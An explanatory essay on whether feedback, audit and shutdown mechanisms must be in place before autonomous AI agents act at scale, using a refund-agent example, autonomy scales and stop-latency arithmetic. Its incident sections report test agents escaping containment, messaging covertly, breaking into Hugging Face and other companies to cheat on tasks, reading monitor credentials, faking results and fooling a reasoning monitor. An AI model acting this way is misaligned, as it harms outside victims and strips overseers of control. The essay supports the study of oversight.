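# Whether feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms must precede the deployment of autonomous agents

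## What the question asks

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as code, web browsers and accounts, with limited human involvement. Because it acts on the world directly, whoever deploys one needs ways to correct it, find out what it did and stop it. People who build, buy and regulate agents disagree about when these mechanisms must exist. The precedence claim is that feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms must work before an agent acts at scale. Opponents argue that nobody can design them well without watching agents in operation, and that rules fixed too early will suit systems that nobody ends up using.

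Scale here means how many actions an agent takes, and how many people and systems those actions reach, in a given time. Deployment means letting an agent act where its actions have effects outside a test, though people disagree about exactly where deployment begins.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because agents have entered the mainstream. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that they are now used in software production, business and personal errands. The rules lag behind. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven.

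### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose an online shoe shop lets an agent manage its refunds, and a customer writes that a pair arrived with a split sole. A chatbot could explain the returns policy and draft a reply, leaving an employee to look up the order and send the money. The agent reads the message, finds the order in the sales database, compares the complaint with the policy, decides the amount, instructs the payment system and writes to the customer. If the payment system rejects the transfer, the agent looks for the cause and tries again.

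Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as a loop in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at what happened and revises the plan, until it finishes the job or has to ask a person. The company's example resembles the refund agent. An agent filing the receipts from a business trip finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap and pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

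Chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of 30 widely used products. If a chatbot misreads the returns policy, an employee may notice before paying a refund, but an agent that makes the same mistake pays the refund itself before anyone can catch the error.

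Experts have no agreed definition of an agent. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it worked with little oversight, broke broad objectives into its own steps, could change things in its surroundings, and could handle vague instructions across related tasks. The refund agent has the first three properties but less of the fourth, since it only does refunds. It still counts as an agent for this question, because the danger comes from acting unsupervised on real accounts.

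How unsupervised is a separate matter from how powerful. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. An agent that can read orders but not send money has a small action-space however little anyone watches it. For autonomy IMDA sets out four degrees, which in the shoe firm would look like this:

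- **The agent proposes and a human operates.** An employee reviews and approves every action.
- **The agent and the human collaborate.** The agent works through the case but needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment. The employee can pause it or take over at any moment.
- **The agent operates and a human approves.** Ordinary refunds go out unseen. Only failures and critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, wait for a person.
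- **The agent operates and a human observes.** Refunds flow day and night without approval. People may check them afterwards and may override the agent by shutting it off.

Scales of this kind began with remotely operated undersea machines. IMDA adapted its version from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels and argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it consult someone before each step. At the top level, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The user no longer gives the approvals that catch individual mistakes at the lower levels, so any remaining control depends on the logs and the switch.

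A single agent can also have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. Dayos first sorted the requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. For the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent resolves the request with the employee who made it, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

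### Feedback, audit and shutdown

A feedback mechanism is a channel by which human judgements of an agent's behaviour change its later behaviour. Suppose a supervisor at the shoe firm notices that the agent refunds express delivery, which the policy excludes. Her judgement counts as feedback only if it changes how the agent handles later refunds. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts (the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in), and a correction can change any of them. A complaints inbox is not a feedback mechanism if nobody uses the complaints to change one of these parts. The firm can reword the instructions or lower the payment limit, but it usually cannot change the model. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of the firms behind those agents do not train the models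 themselves.

An audit mechanism consists of records of what an agent did and on whose authority, together with someone able and entitled to examine them. For each refund, the shoe firm would want the customer's message, the order, the policy clause the agent applied, the amount, the receiving account and the permission under which the payment went out. Firms most easily leave out the permission. IMDA advises recording whether an agent acts independently or on behalf of a particular person, because the same payment means something different if a manager asked for it. The firm also needs access to the log, since it has no audit if only the agent's supplier can open it.

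A shutdown mechanism is the technical means, and the authority, to halt, pause or limit a running agent. Perez argues that both are necessary because a switch is a technical artifact and stopping is an institutional practice. At the shoe firm, for example, someone must be allowed to stop the agent on a Sunday without first reaching the finance director. Mechanisms also differ in scope. One commercial product described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A halt should also leave the system in a safe state, one in which it causes no further harm and no task remains dangerously half done. Stopping an agent after it has marked a return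 as settled, but before it has paid the customer, would not meet this condition.

The three mechanisms depend on one another. People need records to know when to stop an agent. Suppose an agent starts paying some refunds twice. If the firm keeps no usable log, nobody will use the off-switch until the month-end accounts reveal the error. Feng and colleagues make the same point about their most autonomous agents, saying that good monitoring is critical for detecting when to use the switch. If the firm has a log but no switch, the manager can see the double payments but can't stop them. Correcting the agent requires both the log, to find out what to change, and the switch, to prevent further losses while someone changes it. If the firm restarts the agent without correcting it, the double payments resume.

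### Wiener's warning

The problem is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. Part of his evidence was a checkers program that learned from the record of earlier games and, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

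Wiener's argument applies even to machines no cleverer than their makers, because they can act faster than people can respond. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before he can stop the car, and people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it has finished. A slow process can also go wrong before its owner notices. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, Wiener wrote, could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

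Two of Wiener's comparisons bear directly on the claim that these mechanisms must come before deployment. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water without having prepared a way to stop it. Wiener observed that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before finding it. The other comparison is to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because he cannot sense the position of his body and so lacks the information he needs to guide his movements.

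His conclusion, which is quoted more often than his reasoning, was that if we use a machine whose action is too "fast and irrevocable" for us to intervene, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He also asked for something less absolute, that human understanding of such machines should develop in step with their performance. This applies to every later improvement as well as to the first launch.

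### Four strengths of the precedence claim

"Must work before the agent acts at scale" can mean at least four things, each stricter than the one above it in the table.

| Strength | What the shoe firm has in hand before the agent acts at scale | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A document naming who may halt the agent, what the log will contain and who will handle corrections | Whether any of it will exist on the day |
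| Built | A running log, an off-switch and a route from a complaint to a changed instruction | Whether they work under pressure |
| Tested | The results of a drill under realistic conditions, with weekend staff and live volumes, in which people noticed a fault, stopped the payments and put the accounts right | Whether the result holds for more refunds or new tools |
| Tested again at each increase | A fresh drill before every rise in volume, payment limit or access | What no drill has thought to include |

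A simple calculation shows why the step from the third strength to the fourth matters. Suppose the drill shows that half an hour passes between the first faulty refund and the last. At ten refunds a minute, at most 300 faulty payments go out in that time, but at a thousand a minute, up to 30,000 do, even with the same people and the same switch. A delay that was tolerable at the lower volume may therefore be ruinous at the higher one.

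Much of the disagreement over precedence arises because people have different rows of this table in mind. Representative Ted Lieu, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject in the US Congress, writes that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." By itself, that sentence supports only planning. Perez goes further and wants a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it, with the legal mechanisms built now. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom ask for still more in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and widening an agent's access in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it.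 Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to permitted autonomy. Under their proposal, a third party would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and a change in the agent's tools or surroundings would void the certificate.

The agencies' guidance can support either side of the debate if read selectively. Its conclusion, which ASIS International reproduces, calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", which suggests that everything must be ready before deployment. The same passage tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, starting with low-risk tasks, which suggests that they can learn as they deploy. The two are compatible under the fourth strength, where a firm has working mechanisms from the first small step and takes each later step only when evidence supports it.

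Some apparent opponents hold a strong version of the claim. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for relying on assessments made before a system reaches the market, as though its risks would then stay fairly stable. But they also complain that regulators lack the tools to oversee agents and, where necessary, intervene in what they do. They object to testing a system once and then trusting it, not to requiring mechanisms before deployment. Anthropic talks of learning from operation, saying that what it learns from agents that hand work to other agents will shape the oversight it designs for later ones. Its users can already block a tool, require approval before an action and intervene while a task is running, so in the table's terms the company built first and is refining as it goes.

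Other disagreements remain after the sorting. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from July 2026, opposes the effort to force companies to embed such a switch, so it conflicts with Lieu's bill whichever row is chosen. That dispute is about compulsion. The shoe firm could agree with the whole article and still decide, for its own sake, that it wants a tested way to stop the refunds.

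## When deployment begins

All four strengths of the precedence claim require something to be ready before an agent acts at scale, so a firm has to know which moment counts as "before". Companies use "before deployment" for at least five. At the shoe firm they would look like this:

| "Before deployment" can mean before | What the shoe firm does at that point | Outsiders the agent could affect |
|---|---|---|
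| Testing with real tools | Gives the agent invented complaints, but lets it run actual software | Nobody, if every connection leads to a copy; anyone within reach, if one connection is live |
| Internal use | Lets employees ask the agent to look up orders and draft replies | Customers whose records it reads, and any outside service its account can log in to |
| A pilot | Lets it pay refunds to fifty customers who agreed to take part | Those fifty, and anyone it pays by mistake |
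| Public release | Lets it answer any customer who writes in | Every customer, and anyone harmed by a customer who tricks it |
| Wide use | Hands it all refunds, day and night, while other shops adopt the same agent | Thousands of strangers at once, through one shared fault |

A later step in the table does not necessarily expose more outsiders than an earlier one, because the number of people an agent can reach depends on its connections, and the number of actions it takes depends on how many copies are running. If the shoe firm leaves a live payment connection in its test, the test could lose more money than the pilot. Testers may run an agent on a far larger scale than any pilot, as OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did in July 2026. The law also distinguishes other points, such as when a supplier places a product on the market.

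### The Hugging Face incident

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems to learn which safeguards the released version needs. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to find out the most the model could do. In July 2026, agents taking this test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, a habit their training had sometimes rewarded.

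Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after a security incident |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and start exchanging messages with one another |
| July 10 | Agents find working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
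| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the agents that are still active |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's own data |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads its staff to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and blocks ExploitGym from running |
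| July 21 | OpenAI makes its part in the intrusion public |
| July 23 | OpenAI has by now shut down all the work it knows of that uses the family of models mainly responsible |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it found after July 23 |

Hugging Face therefore discovered and ended the intrusion without help from the company whose agents had caused it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described a weekend campaign that left more than 17,000 recorded events, and said it still did not know which model had driven the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had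 tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The counts are approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and sifted them with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

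About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale, though the copies in the test had reduced safeguards. A rule requiring working mechanisms before public release would have missed both models, because Sol had already been released and OpenAI didn't plan to release the prototype. A rule tied to internal use would have done little better, since a few OpenAI researchers were already using the prototype in their work.

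Feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms may need to be in place even before testing starts. On May 26, in a research workload that OpenAI has not connected with the July break-in, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. Some training runs had already given agents access to the internet. If deployment begins when an agent's actions have effects outside a test, OpenAI's agents were deployed weeks before the break-in, although nobody had decided to deploy them.

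### Warnings that OpenAI missed

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the improvised message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

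A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed a shared internal service, which went down late on July 4. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it, so they took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. But the leaders handling the incident did not understand the significance of the message board. The tests resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

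OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. They didn't, partly because the company had misclassified the events. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, also by OpenAI, explains that the company first understood even the break-in primarily as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that resorted to forbidden strategies when their tasks were hard. Engineers who think they have a software flaw will repair the software and restart the agents. OpenAI's engineers did so on July 7, and the agents then looked for another flaw.

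On July 19, eight days after the first breach at Hugging Face, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the decisive alert. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

So on June 27 OpenAI had records, an alarm and people who could have stopped the run. It had no settled rule about who should stop a run on this kind of evidence, and no reliable way to get what one team knew in May to another team in July. A realistic drill might have exposed both gaps. OpenAI has since told its staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

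### Safeguards that the test left out

OpenAI's customers would have received these models with several protections that the test lacked. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise the infrastructure around them. Adding the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary product could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also tested its review system on a set of the July transcripts. The system uses a second model to check risky actions before an agent takes them. According to OpenAI's technical report, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

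OpenAI also monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Before July, this monitoring covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident occurred. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

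These figures deserve some caution. OpenAI calls the experiments on its product safeguards preliminary, and Wijk and colleagues did not check whether the safeguards work, because that was outside the scope of their inquiry. The claim about monitoring refers to the system OpenAI was running by late August, after studying the incident, and the July version might have done worse. Paging the security team also does not guarantee that anyone will stop the agents, as the response on June 27 had shown.

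Some of the mechanisms did not exist yet. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of work or type of agent, which helps explain why the shutdowns took from July 19 to July 29. But the protections that would probably have made the most difference already existed. OpenAI had applied them to its products rather than everywhere its agents could act, as a company naturally will if it thinks of deployment as release.

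### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its test runs for similar cases. It identified three incidents the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, and disclosed it on September 9. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

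In all four cases Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was online by mistake. The outcomes differed:

- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abandon its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
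- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Anthropic held the transcripts but had not noticed either, because nobody had been examining them closely enough. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and the January case went undetected for about seven months.

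Here too, products had protections that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A different safeguard, which screens the actions of its coding agents, would have blocked two of them. But one of its newer monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Firms therefore cannot assume that a monitor will work in a test just because they switched it on.

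Other developers have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Because that count includes both harm to outsiders and misconduct that stayed within the company, it cannot be used to determine how often tests harm outsiders.

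### The burden on testing

The incidents suggest that feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms should work before an agent is placed anywhere it could reach outsiders if a single barrier failed, whatever its developer calls the stage. OpenAI had tried to isolate its test and Anthropic thought its partner's environment was offline, so a rule that applied only when testers believed an agent had outside access would have failed in both cases.

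For the most capable agents, this covers nearly every test with tools. AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in a November 18 paper. The company now monitors all internal use of its models with tools because isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

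People who run these tests have reason to resist. They switch safeguards off because a filter that blocked every attack would prevent them from learning what the model could do for a criminal who got past it. If testing becomes slow and expensive, developers may also do less of it and release models whose dangers nobody has measured. Incidents are also rare. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six runs out of 141,006, so almost all the extra effort would go into watching tests in which nothing happened.

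*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, and that the company "incurred great cost" in building them. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. These costs weren't all incurred to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, since OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. Even so, experts Fortune consulted estimated that the computing used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, and permanently adding 20% to the computing for parts of training could easily cost more. A developer that considered only its own costs might therefore prefer an occasional incident. The case for the requirement has to rest on the costs to Hugging Face and the other victims, who had no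 say in the tests.

The objection applies mostly to safeguards that change what an agent does, and much less to mechanisms that watch and stop it. A filter that refuses dangerous requests would spoil a test of dangerous abilities. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts an engineer doesn't change those abilities, and neither does an unused shutdown switch. False alarms will still cut some runs short, and testers will have to repeat them. The product instructions behind OpenAI's hundredfold reduction are a harder case, because telling an agent to stay within bounds might also make it try less hard at the permitted task. Testers could reasonably leave those instructions out, but the monitor and the switch would then matter more.

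Some tests need the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Simulations are a poor substitute for such tests. When Anthropic recreated the incident in a simulation, two newer models took the severely harmful action about 30% of the time, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is wary of predicting how they would act on real systems. Forbidding live tests would lose information that nobody can get elsewhere, but very little would be lost by requiring someone to watch each test with the means to end it.

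The burden need not fall equally on everyone. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing with tools that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so researchers who work with weaker models are exempt. But capability is not a sufficient guide, because the Claude models in the first three incidents needed only basic, well-known techniques once they were online. A weaker agent with an open internet connection may need more monitoring than a stronger one without it. The extra work could also be hardest for university groups and small testing firms, which cannot spread it over thousands of runs. If it made them stop testing, developers would be left to check their own models. Large developers could reduce that risk by supplying monitors along with the model access they already provide.

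The requirement would barely affect the shoe firm. It has no reason to switch off its supplier's safeguards, and it can test the refund agent on a copy of the order database without giving the agent any way to send money. It needs the log, someone to read it and the off-switch by the time it connects the agent to the real payment system, even if the agent will handle only ten complaints invented by staff.

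## What it takes to stop a running agent

A single off-switch may not be enough to stop the shoe firm's refund agent, because an agent is at least two pieces of software. To issue a refund, the model outputs a text request, and a separate program that holds the firm's account details reads it and sends the money. The two often run on servers that belong to different companies, and either can keep running after the other stops.

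This separation, which Perez draws in *The Law of Stop*, helps anyone who wants to intervene. The program is conventional software, so the firm can close its account or cut its connection whatever the model produces. But people who talk about stopping an agent may have quite different actions in mind:

| Kind of stop | At the shoe firm | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent keeps its place in the work and waits for someone to release it | Payments it has already sent to the bank |
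| Throttle | The firm slows the agent from ten refunds a minute to one | The fault, at a tenth of the speed |
| Withdrawal of permissions | The agent can read orders and answer customers but can no longer send money | Promises of refunds that nobody will pay |
| Revocation of credentials | The payment system rejects the agent's digital key | Anything the agent does through its other accounts |
| Cut-off by a cloud provider | The hosting company shuts down the server that runs the agent's program | Any copy of the program on another server |
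| Withdrawal of the model | The supplier stops running the model for all its customers | Instructions that the program received before the withdrawal |

Perez also lists the processors and the power supply as places where someone could intervene. Cutting the power is the crudest option, and it may corrupt the logs that people need to work out what happened.

The stops near the bottom of the table can affect people who had nothing to do with the fault. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had shown a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after the company had trained a filter to block the method. A shop whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost it, perhaps halfway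 through a batch of payments.

A firm that knows what is causing the harm should therefore use the narrowest stop that ends it. If the shoe firm knows only that money is disappearing, it may do better to revoke all of the agent's credentials and restore them one at a time.

None of these actions reverses what the agent has already done. Its messages have been sent, its orders have been placed, and the customers who received two refunds still have both. Recovering the money is a separate job that may take weeks, and some customers will refuse to return it.

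### Stopping in a safe state

Suppose the agent pays the day's 400 refunds in one run each evening. For each refund, it instructs the bank and then marks the order as paid. An employee notices something odd and stops the agent during refund 251, after it has instructed the bank but before it has marked the order. The last 149 customers still need their refunds, but the firm's records also list the 251st customer as unpaid, so restarting the run will pay her twice.

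The agent has stopped, but the firm is not yet in a safe state. The firm still needs to find out which refunds went through, ensure that a restart won't repeat them, and find someone to pay the remaining 149 customers. Programmers have standard remedies for the first two problems. The program can log each step before taking it, and it can give each refund a unique reference so that the bank can reject a second payment with the same one. When it receives a stop command, it can also finish the current refund and start no more.

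Letting the agent finish its current refund takes time, though, and that refund may be the harmful one. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and shutting a machine down in a controlled way. The shoe firm needs both kinds of stop, a controlled one if it suspects a bookkeeping error and an immediate one if the agent is sending money to a thief.

Stopping a system can also make it dangerous. Perez recounts the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013, in which a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed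 47 people.

The shoe firm would face a small version of this problem if its agent also screened refunds for fraud. Stopping the agent would stop the screening, so any refunds employees then paid by hand would go out unchecked. The firm has to identify what depends on the running agent before it chooses a safe state.

### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a working stop depends on the answers to four questions. What can people technically stop? Who may stop it? What evidence justifies a stop? And whose knowledge counts when people decide? He compares agents with three older technologies for which engineers and lawmakers have had to settle these matters:

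| | What people can stop | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard that anyone can see | Any bystander's |
| Process plant | The process, in stages; an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Instrument readings that cross a set limit | Certified experts' and officials' |
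| Railway | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals with meanings fixed in a rule book | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agent | Parts of the system, while others may carry on | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgement, from records the agent may have corrupted | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

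A stop button is not enough, even on an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

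The people who can stop a process at a chemical plant may misread the evidence. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed a familiar condensation problem, but the cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they treated signs of misbehaving agents as a security fault.

An agent could be made to stop whenever it loses contact with its monitor. Some researchers propose building this rule into processors, which would run only while someone kept renewing their authorisation. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 applied the same principle. The guard of a stalled train walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

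Giving many people the power to stop a system also makes misuse easier. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. Unlike an escalator's stop button, an agent's stop command therefore needs a check on who is giving it.

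Perez thinks agents are the hardest of the four cases because they combine the difficulties of the other three and may also work around a stop. Some agents are easier to stop than others. If the refund agent can only send money through one account that the firm controls, stopping the payments is almost as simple as stopping an escalator. Stopping them is much harder if the agent has a dozen accounts and can start other agents. A firm can therefore make an agent easier to stop by giving it less access from the start.

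### How much harm happens before the stop

Stop latency is the time from the first harmful action to the last. It includes the time to detect the fault, the time to decide what to do and the time to halt the agent. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, its total is:

**harm before the stop = harmful actions per minute × harm per action × stop latency**

Suppose that at six one evening a software update makes the refund agent start paying every refund twice. The agent now handles ten refunds a minute, around the clock, and the average extra payment is $60, so the firm loses $600 a minute. If the firm has made no preparations, a clerk discovers the fault when she checks the accounts at nine the next morning. She spends an hour reaching a manager who is allowed to stop the agent, and he spends ten minutes finding out how. By then the fault has lasted 970 minutes and the firm has lost $582,000.

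Preparation could shorten each part of the delay:

| Part of the delay | Unprepared | Prepared | Saving if the firm improves only this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 900 minutes | 5 minutes, with an alert for two payments on one order | $537,000 |
| Decide | 60 minutes | 10 minutes, with an employee on call who may stop the agent | $30,000 |
| Halt | 10 minutes | 1 minute, with a tested switch | $5,400 |
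| All three | 970 minutes | 16 minutes | $572,400 |

Nearly all of the time saved comes from the alert. The off-switch gets most of the public attention but accounts for less than 1% of the time saved. Once the alert exists, reaching a manager takes up an hour of the remaining 75 minutes, so the next most valuable step is deciding in advance who may stop the agent.

These numbers are invented, and other cases will have other bottlenecks. At OpenAI in July 2026, detection was slow, and so was halting, because the company had no tool for finding every run that used the models involved. Each minute matters in very fast systems. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

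The firm can also reduce the other two terms in the formula. A throttle lowers the number of actions per minute, and a payment limit caps the harm from each one. For dangerous actions, Perez also recommends a waiting period before they become irreversible. If the shoe firm's bank holds each refund for 30 minutes, only the latency beyond 30 minutes costs money. The prepared firm stops the agent after 16 minutes, cancels every faulty payment and loses nothing. The unprepared firm still loses $564,000 because it does not know that it should cancel the payments while it can.

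The formula fits a steady fault like this one better than an agent that gains access as it goes. If an agent steals a password in the first hour and uses it to enter ten more systems in the second, it does much more damage per minute later on. It is also not always clear when harm began, because an agent may drift from its task through a series of individually reasonable steps. But people may be able to detect this drift before any harm occurs. In one experiment that Perez cites, a monitor flagged about 95% of violations, an average of nearly four steps in advance.

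### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often people stop harmful AI systems. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez had fixed these questions beforehand, and he settled disagreements between the two systems by rules he had registered in advance or by his own judgement.

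He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 76 of the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems. Government agencies ordered the stop in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical cut-off built into the system stopped it in only 32.

In none of the 1,213 incidents was a stop impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not, like the riders who passed the escalator button. In the other 632 something was missing, either the technology to stop the system or the legal or institutional authority to make someone use it. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

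| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

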